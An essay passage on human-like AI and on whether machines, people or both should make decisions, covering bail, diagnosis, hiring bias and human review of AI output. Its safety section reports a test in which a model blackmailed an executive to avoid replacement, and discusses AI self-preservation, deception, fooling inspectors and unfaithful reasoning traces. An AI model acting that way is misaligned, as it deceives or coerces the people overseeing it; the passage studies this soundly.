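Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in the same month. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or hurt themselves after using the service. A group of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company had marketed its characters as harmless entertainment despite knowing of serious risks. They described the characters as "designed to mimic human conversation", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

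If the allegations are true, they count heavily against the idea that imitation is harmless, because the chatbots had no authority over anyone. But not all of the allegations concern imitation. A website written in impersonal prose could also give dangerous medical advice. Excessive agreeableness is a separate fault from human-likeness, since good human friends sometimes argue with us. Only the claim that simulated compassion made people trust the bad advice concerns imitation.

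### Machines that seem conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, writing as chief executive of Microsoft AI, objected to a different kind of imitation in *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person* (2025). People can't observe another being's consciousness directly, so they infer it from behaviour. Suleyman argued that a developer could build a system that gave every outward sign of consciousness by combining abilities that already existed or soon would, such as fluent speech, long memory, a consistent personality and claims to have feelings. He called such a system "seemingly conscious AI" and expected it within two or three years.

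He worried that many people would believe the machine had feelings, whether or not it did, and that some would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, which would divide society and draw concern away from people and animals. He thought such a system would exist only if somebody deliberately built it, so developers could instead make AI that never claims to suffer or to want things for itself.

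Kirk and colleagues' trial supports one step of this argument. After a month, people who used a warm version of a chatbot scored 5 points higher on a scale of belief that AI is conscious, and 11 points higher on whether it seems conscious. A single conversation had no lasting effect on belief that AI is conscious. Most participants still thought that AI wasn't conscious, but companies can evidently shift opinion by changing a chatbot's manner.

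The best reply to Suleyman is that a design can make an AI seem either more or less conscious than it is. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that an AI system should provoke emotional reactions that suit its actual capacities and moral status. A chatbot with no inner life shouldn't make people grieve for it. But if some future system does have experiences, training it to deny them would hide evidence of them and make cruelty easier. Suleyman answers that there is no evidence that current AI is conscious, while Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic chance some AI will be in the near future.

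That disagreement matters less for the chatbots in the lawsuits. A company that scripts a character to say it longs for the user has produced no evidence about the character's feelings, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo's rule would forbid this as firmly as Suleyman's would. The reply is a strong argument against permanently banning AI that seems conscious, but it doesn't justify faking signs of consciousness to keep customers.

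### Copying people's faults

Hiring is a good place to look for prejudices that language models have copied from human writing, because researchers have measured prejudice among human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious applications. Those with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls than identical ones with Black-sounding names. Wilson and Caliskan ran a similar experiment in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), using three language models that match documents to one another. They put different names on more than 500 real résumés and compared how well the models matched each version to a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and women's names in only 11%.

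A copied prejudice can do more damage than the original, because thousands of employers may use the same model. Still, imitation doesn't explain every bias. Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), tested newer chat models on realistic hiring tasks and found differences of up to 12% in interview rates, this time in favour of Black and female candidates. Training after the imitation stage may have overcorrected. Either bias deprives somebody of a job only when an employer acts on the model's ranking, so this harm depends partly on delegation.

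### Is human-like AI safer?

Safety researchers disagree about whether a powerful AI would be less dangerous if it thought more like a person. One argument that it would be is that people have a lifetime's practice at predicting other people and almost none at predicting other kinds of mind. Many language models offer a practical version of this advantage because they work through hard problems in written steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a person or another program can read those steps for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Nobody could do that with a system that reasoned only in numbers.

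Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor AI through its written reasoning fragile. The written steps don't always reflect what produced the answer. Training by reward may also push them away from ordinary language, since the reward depends on the result, whether or not anyone can follow the working. ELIZA is another reason for caution, because a human-like surface can make people confident in baseless predictions.

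Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out much of the opposing case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were concerned about AI that contains a detailed model of people, especially of what people approve of. Suppose engineers ask a system for a bridge design and inspect the result. If the system models only steel and loads, their inspection is an independent check. If it has also learned what inspectors like to see, it may produce a design that looks safe to them but isn't, so passing inspection is no longer much evidence of safety. Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that a system that models people in enough detail might come to contain something like a human agent, with aims that nobody intended.

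Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that training AI to imitate people and then to please them can produce deception and self-preservation, because people lie and want to stay alive. They propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and takes no actions in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would treat a human statement as something to explain. Given a text in which a politician denies taking a bribe, it would estimate the probability that the politician took one, while an imitator would learn to produce convincing denials.

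Some test results look like the behaviour Bengio and colleagues fear. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The models learned that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Imitation is a plausible cause, because many people in novels and news stories behave this way when threatened. Another is that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. That would be true even of a machine that was nothing like a human.

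Much of the dispute therefore depends on where self-preservation comes from. If it comes mostly from human text, less human-like AI would be safer. If it comes mostly from pursuing goals, removing the goals matters more, and a human-like system that only answers questions might be fairly safe. Bengio and colleagues want to remove both, which is the cautious choice but would mean giving up a lot, since the leading models all began by learning from human text and customers want software that acts. Kumar and Garrabrant also accept a drawback, because it is hard to build AI that does what people want without telling it anything about people. Their advice therefore suits engineering problems much better than nursing or teaching.

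### How imitation leads to delegation

A human-like machine that does no harm by itself may still make people more willing to let machines decide. In 1966, Weizenbaum observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that somebody had to judge how far to believe it. He saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program like ELIZA could create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of "judgment deserving of credibility".

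Kirk and colleagues' trial gives this worry some experimental support. People relied more on the warm versions of the AI than on the cold ones, though they didn't rate the warm versions as more helpful. The measure of reliance included whether people acted on the AI's advice or used its information. The effect was under 3 points out of 100, and the trial tested conversations with a chatbot, not decisions about loans or medical treatment. The effect could still add to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

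Giving machines human abilities makes delegation tempting in a more direct way. A calculator can do only the arithmetic in an insurance clerk's job, but a system that can read letters, question claimants and write replies can do nearly all of it, including deciding which claims to refuse. An insurer that buys such a system to do the clerk's work may hand over those decisions without ever asking whether a machine should make them.

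Weizenbaum suggested a remedy for the illusion, though it doesn't address the insurer's savings. ELIZA worked by concealing what it didn't understand. He thought a useful successor would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that the user could correct them. A machine can do this in ordinary human language, for example by telling a loan officer that it has no information about why an applicant's income fell.

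## Do machines decide better than people?

The main argument against reserving decisions for people is that people often decide worse than machines. Psychologists found evidence for this decades before language models existed, using formulas that a clerk could work out by hand.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The American psychologist Paul Meehl began the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He gathered about twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions with those made by formula, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or whether a recruit would pass a training course. The professionals used what Meehl called clinical prediction, which meant thinking about each case and forming an impression. Statistical prediction combines the facts about a case using a fixed formula or model. In almost every study, the formula did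 at least as well as the professionals.

Later evidence mostly agreed with Meehl. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than professionals. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while professionals did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. Experienced professionals fared no better against the formulas than beginners, and professionals tended to fall further behind when their information included an interview with the person.

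Formulas don't even have to be good ones. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined formulas of this kind:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is a fact about the case, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, and each w is that fact's weight. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, also tried equal weights and random weights, as long as each fact counted in the right direction.

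Suppose a university must choose between an applicant with a test score of 750 and an average grade of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. The average applicant has 680 and 3.5, and the standard deviations are 70 and 0.2. The first applicant is one standard deviation above average on the test and one below on grades, for a total of 0. The second is average on the test and one above on grades, for a total of 1, so the university should take the second. The table gives the correlation between predictions and what happened later, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

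| What they predicted | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, as judged by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, as judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| How Oregon's professors would later rate its students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

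Fitted weights did worse than equal weights in three of the four rows because weights fitted to a small set of past cases partly reflect chance patterns in that set.

Dawes thought that people were good at knowing which facts matter and bad at combining them. He cited a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Expert doctors examined tissue samples, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did. The formula still relied on doctors to examine the samples, so this is an argument for giving machines one part of the work, combining the facts.

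He also described an experiment in which 43 loan officers tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They could see five financial ratios they had asked for, and on average they judged 74% of the firms correctly. Anyone who had looked only at the ratio of assets to liabilities would have judged 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better than that.

A formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with students' later success, and the admissions committee's had a correlation of 0.2. A university dean who heard this told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in students' success, against 4% for the committee, and asked why anyone supposed that the other 84% was predictable. He thought people reject formulas as inaccurate because they imagine that someone could do much better. In *Epistemology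 and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), the philosophers Bishop and Trout concluded from such findings that experts should sometimes ignore most of their evidence and hand their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve".

### Noise

A formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer when given the same facts. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about unwanted variation between judgements that should agree. At one insurance company, they had underwriters price the same cases independently. Executives had guessed that the typical difference between two underwriters would be about 10%, but it was 55%. A customer might therefore be quoted €8,000 or €14,000 depending on which underwriter handled the case.

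Noise adds to error in a precise way. If an organisation measures its errors by squaring them and taking the average, then

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is how far the judgements are from the truth on average and noise is their standard deviation. Suppose a borrower's real risk of default is 12%, and half the officers in a bank would put it at 6% and half at 18%. They are right on average, so they have no bias, but each is 6 points out and the average squared error is 36. A model that always puts this borrower's risk at 15% has a bias of 3 points and no noise, so its error is 9. The model is never right about her and still does better than the officers.

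This helps explain an odd result in Dawes's paper. Psychologists used an expert's past judgements to build a formula that predicted what the expert would say about a case, then compared the formula's and the expert's predictions with what happened. The formula was usually more accurate, since it left out the expert's bad days. Dawes warned against reading too much into this, because formulas with random weights did about as well as those with weights copied from experts. The copied formulas had therefore probably captured little of the experts' insight beyond which facts to count and whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

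### Bail in New York

Most of these early studies were small, and a wrong guess about a student's grades does little harm. Bail decisions have higher stakes. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law told judges to base that decision on the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of roughly 750,000 bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model on defendants' age, charge and criminal record, but not race, to predict who would miss a court date. In cases the model hadn't been trained on, judges had released about half of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

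It is harder to show that the model would have done better overall, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if they had been free. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with loans. If an officer approved a loan that a model would have refused, the lender can check whether the borrower repaid. If the officer refused a loan that the model would have approved, there is no repayment record to check. Old records can therefore test a model where it is stricter than people, but not directly where it is more lenient.

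Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so both kinds of judge see much the same mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record because they were all released, and have the model pick the ten riskiest to "jail" on paper. That leaves 80 free, as many as the strict judge released, and the researchers can count how many in each group missed court. The model chose whom to jail better than the strict judges did.

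The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as before, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here chiefly means missing court, but Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of offence, including violent ones. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. It would free some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers used released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. If judges had jailed them for good reasons that the records don't show, the real gains would be smaller.

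A correct decision in this study is one that jails the people most likely to miss court. A judge gets no credit for releasing a father because he would lose his job if he spent a month in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have other aims, and test several, but a simulation can include only the aims that someone has specified. The economist Ashesh Rambachan studied judges in the same city with a method that assumes less about their aims, and reached a more cautious conclusion. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of these judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The true share could be much larger, but the estimate doesn't show that most judges make such mistakes.

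### When the machine doesn't win

Some machines do no better than the people they might replace. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed them short descriptions of real defendants. The volunteers correctly predicted 62% of the time whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts had used for years, was right 65% of the time. But *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment under other conditions. The original volunteers had learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges almost never do. Without that feedback, people did worse than the algorithms, and they also did worse when they had more facts about each defendant to combine, as Dawes would have expected.

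*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a clearer case of machines deciding worse than a person. Researchers gave a judge a risk score in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the others. A correct decision meant imposing cash bail only on people who would otherwise have misbehaved. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have led to worse decisions.

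The trial's findings are compatible with the New York study's because the two tested different machines. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model to make the exact prediction they wanted, using hundreds of thousands of decisions from the same city. The trial tested a ready-made score and a general-purpose language model. A court that buys a ready-made score has no reason to expect the same gains as in the New York study.

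### Doctors

AI has recently beaten doctors at diagnosis by wide margins. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. Participants began with a few lines about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before naming the disease. Experienced doctors from Britain and the United States diagnosed 20% of their cases correctly on average. Microsoft's system, in which a language model played a panel of doctors with different roles, got 80% right and spent less on tests.

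Another language model marked an answer correct if it matched the journal's published diagnosis. The journal prints these cases because they are hard to diagnose, and the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines. The 20% is therefore weak evidence of how well doctors diagnose in ordinary practice, where most patients have something common and the doctor can look things up.

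In *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (released in 2024 and extended in 2025), Peter Brodeur and colleagues used more ordinary patients. They gave two senior doctors and OpenAI's o1 model the written records of fewer than 80 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the patient's eventual diagnosis or came very close. Using only the notes staff made when the patient arrived, the model was right about two thirds of the time and the doctors about half. The gap narrowed as more information came in.

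OpenAI and other companies have since released much stronger models, so these results probably understate what AI can now do with a written record. But somebody had to take the patient's pulse and decide that the colour of her skin was worth noting, which is the part of the work Dawes thought people did well. A diagnosis is also only part of a medical decision. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose different treatments, and neither study scored that choice. Trials of doctors who use AI measure something different, because a doctor may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

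### Judges and language models

Researchers can check a prediction against what later happens, but they usually can't check a ruling on a point of law that way, so comparisons between AI and judges depend heavily on what the researchers count as a good decision.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The judges had to decide an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case. Some read about a sympathetic defendant and some about an unsympathetic one, and the lower court's ruling either followed precedent or departed from it. The judges' decisions depended more on sympathy than on precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended more on precedent, as law students' decisions had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by rewording its instructions, but failed.

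This experiment measured which facts changed the outcome. It had no right answer, so readers have to decide which pattern they prefer. The newest follow-up did have one. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture that Eric Posner gave in April 2026, describes a dispute in which the judge must work out which state's law applies. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models applied the governing rules every time and made no mistakes.

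Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges soon. He sees its strictness, which law students share, as a possible weakness. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked. He thinks published opinions give an official story about how judges decide, and models learn that story without the experience and sense of circumstance that also shape real decisions. He added that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

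His question about law students is less damaging than it sounds. A defendant has no obvious interest in a judge who rules against him because he seems unpleasant, and on a technical question about which state's law applies, experience can add little beyond getting the answer right. The objection matters much more where the law requires judges to consider the person, as it often does in sentencing. The follow-up tested very little judgement, in the sense used here, because the rules had already settled the answer.

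Other researchers have tested models on vaguer legal ideas. Many cases depend on what a "reasonable person" would have done, and Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports a comparison of chatbots with people on such questions. The chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends. Because success meant agreeing with people, a chatbot couldn't have outperformed them.

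AI judges may also be too easy to persuade. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of the legal arguments could significantly influence every major model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. Good arguments should influence judges, but one side may have the better argument because it could afford the better lawyer, which is a problem with human judges too. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for the narrower job of working out what a contract or statute means.

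### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard example of when a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that there is a 90% chance he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction, because the injury will keep him at home and broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

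The plumber with the broken wrist is a similar case. Improving how the bank's model combines its facts would not help her, because the decisive fact is not among them.

People too often think they have found a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overriding a formula. An officer who reads that an applicant "seemed very determined" may treat this as decisive when it predicts nothing. Dawes recalled a hospital that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, though nobody had ever found a clinician who made fewer. Staff could see the formula's mistakes but had no similar list of their own. Kleinberg and colleagues found a related pattern in New York, where a model of how judges usually decide did better than the judges themselves, even though only the judges saw the defendants in court. What the judges noticed there seems to have misled them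 more often than it helped.

So people have an advantage over machines only when they know a specific fact that is missing from the data and has a clear effect on the outcome. Language models may narrow this exception further, since a system that can read the plumber's letter can take her wrist into account, and could even write to ask why her income fell. The system still depends on somebody telling it the relevant fact, and a frightened or confused applicant may not know which fact to mention.

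### Wrong targets and repeated errors

A model can also be very good at predicting the wrong thing. Developers need an outcome that somebody has recorded, and it may be only a proxy for what people care about. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals were using to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the algorithm predicted cost accurately, testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed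 the problem.

Proxies cause trouble even when people label the data by hand. *Judging facts, judging norms* concerns models that decide whether something breaks a rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in a block of flats. Developers often ask people a factual question, "Does this dog look aggressive?", and treat a yes as a violation. When researchers asked people whether the dog broke the rule, people reported fewer violations, because they are more lenient when they know they are passing judgement. A model that learns from the factual answers will therefore judge more harshly than the people who supplied them would.

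A formula reflects the time and place its data came from, so it can become less accurate when conditions change. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of those who developed sepsis, and did much worse than its developer had reported. People also struggle when conditions change, but a nurse can notice that something is odd. A model keeps producing scores in the usual format, so somebody has to keep checking them against what happens to patients.

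Inconsistent decisions are unfair, but they give people a second chance, which they lose when every decision-maker uses the same model. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the people who would have repaid. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same good borrower is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three use the same model, it is one in ten. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, but with a shared model many more good borrowers can't get a loan from any of the lenders.

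Buying models from different companies may not prevent them from making the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

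People can find a repeated error and fix it everywhere at once, which they can't do with the scattered errors of several thousand loan officers. Obermeyer and colleagues could diagnose the hospital algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' records, and its maker could change what it predicted. But this only helps if someone checks, and the hospital algorithm had been in use for years before anyone outside the company examined it.

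## Does giving a person the final say improve decisions?

People and machines tend to make different mistakes, so a natural compromise is to let the machine propose a decision and give a person the final say. A loan officer could then catch the refusal that didn't account for a broken wrist and leave the other decisions alone. Whether this works depends on how often people override the machine when they should and when they shouldn't.

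### What happens on average

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) automates the summarising of experiments on people who work with AI. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the results, then repeat the process as new papers appear. The October 2026 run pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all about generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

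Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in a unit that works for any kind of score:

g = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and researchers adjust g slightly when the groups are small. If the standard deviation on an exam is 10 marks, a g of 0.53 means 5.3 extra marks, enough to lift an average candidate above about 70% of unaided candidates, and a g of −0.35 means 3.5 fewer marks.

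The finding that people hold AI back rests on much less evidence than the finding that AI helps people, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. Studies have mostly tested whether AI helps people, but a hospital deciding whether to keep a reviewer needs to know whether the person helps the AI. Excluding the most unusual experiments shrinks the negative result to −0.20. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or bank. The researchers checked their AI agents on only 30 papers at each stage.

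*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same three researchers, did not include AI agents. It covered 106 experiments and found a similar pattern, in which people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution that most of those experiments predate today's language models. The newer analysis largely resolves that concern, since it found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

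In over 95% of the systems covered by the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Combining the two worked better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

### The arithmetic of overriding

Simple arithmetic explains most of this pattern. Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A reviewer looks at every answer, replaces a share c of the wrong answers with right ones, and spoils a share f of the right answers by changing them. Accuracy after review is then

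a + c(1 − a) − fa

A reviewer might correct half of the AI's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly overturn a tenth of its right answers (f = 0.1). If the AI gets 70 of 100 cases right, the reviewer corrects 15 of its 30 errors and overturns 7 right answers, so accuracy rises to 78%. If the AI gets 90 right, the same reviewer corrects 5 errors and overturns 9 right answers, so accuracy falls to 86%. Review lowers accuracy in the second case because the AI makes fewer errors that the reviewer can correct and gives more right answers that the reviewer can overturn.

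Review therefore raises accuracy only when

c ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

When an AI is right 90% of the time, a human reviewer improves its accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they have to be more than 99 times as likely.

People who are good at a task are more likely to meet this condition. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds in photographs and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone scored 81% on the birds and reached 90% with the AI's help, so they fixed at least 63% of its errors. On the reviews, people alone scored only 55% and reached 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at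 telling when to trust it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of an AI model's errors people could correct. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and volunteers recruited online answered questions on subjects from science to spotting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the volunteers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The volunteers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%. A rule that chose between them based on their confidence reached 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Specialists would probably have corrected more errors.

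Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though some are much worse than others. Suppose a missed AI error costs K times as much as a wrong override. Review prevents harm worth Kc(1 − a) and causes harm worth fa, so it pays when

K > fa ÷ [c(1 − a)]

The table applies this to the same reviewer, with c = 0.5 and f = 0.1.

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy after review | Review pays if K is above |
|---|---|---|
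| 70% | 78% | 0.5 |
| 83% | 83% | 1 |
| 90% | 86% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 90% | 20 |

Suppose software declares breast scans healthy and is right 99% of the time. Missing a tumour may well be more than 20 times as bad as calling a healthy woman back for another test. If it is, having a person review those scans is worthwhile even though it increases the total number of mistakes.

The value of K depends on whose losses count. If a bank wrongly refuses the plumber a loan for her van, it loses some interest, but if it wrongly overrides a refusal, it may lose most of €15,000. K is therefore well below 1 for the bank. The plumber can't work without a van, so for her K may be very high. She and the bank could disagree about whether review is worthwhile even if they agree on how accurate the model and the loan officer are.

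### Doctors who consult a language model

Some of the most careful trials of people working with AI have involved doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to OpenAI's GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnoses of written cases. According to a review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, access made no significant difference, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the doctors who used it. Another trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors five cases that required choosing tests and treatments. Doctors with GPT-4 did better than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

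In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) thought the way doctors used the AI was holding them back. They wrote instructions that made GPT-4 analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the doctor's, and criticise both. Of their 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and 43 gave their own answers first, then used the AI as a second opinion.

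| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis with customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Choosing tests and treatments | 36% | 43% | 44% |

The 75% is the score for the second-opinion group's own first answers. There was no separate group without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from having another look. After the second opinion, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

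In all three trials, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, though the gap was large only in the first. So none of the trials is evidence that the doctors improved on the AI. AI has improved since then, which makes it harder for a reviewer to help. But these doctors, like those in the earlier comparisons with AI, worked from written cases and could not examine a patient.

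### Following bad advice

Automation bias lowers c, because a reviewer who checks too little lets errors through. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for this bias in 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them received its real recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

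Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because the group given flawed advice also received sound advice on three cases. If those doctors did as well as the others on the cases with sound advice, their scores on the cases with flawed advice fell by about twice as much as the averages suggest. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

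The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. But 20 hours of training didn't stop flawed advice from misleading them. Bad advice in half of all cases is far more than a hospital should tolerate, and doctors who are used to a reliable system may be less suspicious than those in the trial.

Part of the explanation is that language models write well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Unlike a formula, which gives only a number, ChatGPT gives a paragraph of plausible reasons even when its diagnosis is wrong.

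### Misusing good advice

People also ignore machines that are right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was given only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the clinical history did.

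The radiologists did move towards the AI's predictions, but they made two mistakes in using them. Agarwal and colleagues describe both with a formula for how a person combines evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

A person who weighs everything correctly has b = d = 1. A person with automation bias has b larger than d, so they give the AI too much weight relative to their own reading. These radiologists had b smaller than d, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

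The other mistake was double counting. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so their assessments may be based on the same shadow. Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by 4. If the prediction is based on separate evidence, the odds should rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If it is based only on the shadow the radiologist already saw, the odds should stay at 4 to 1. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as separate but gives it half its proper weight will multiply the odds by 2, the square root of 4, and arrive at 8 to 1, or 89%, which is too low if the AI has found something new and too high if it hasn't.

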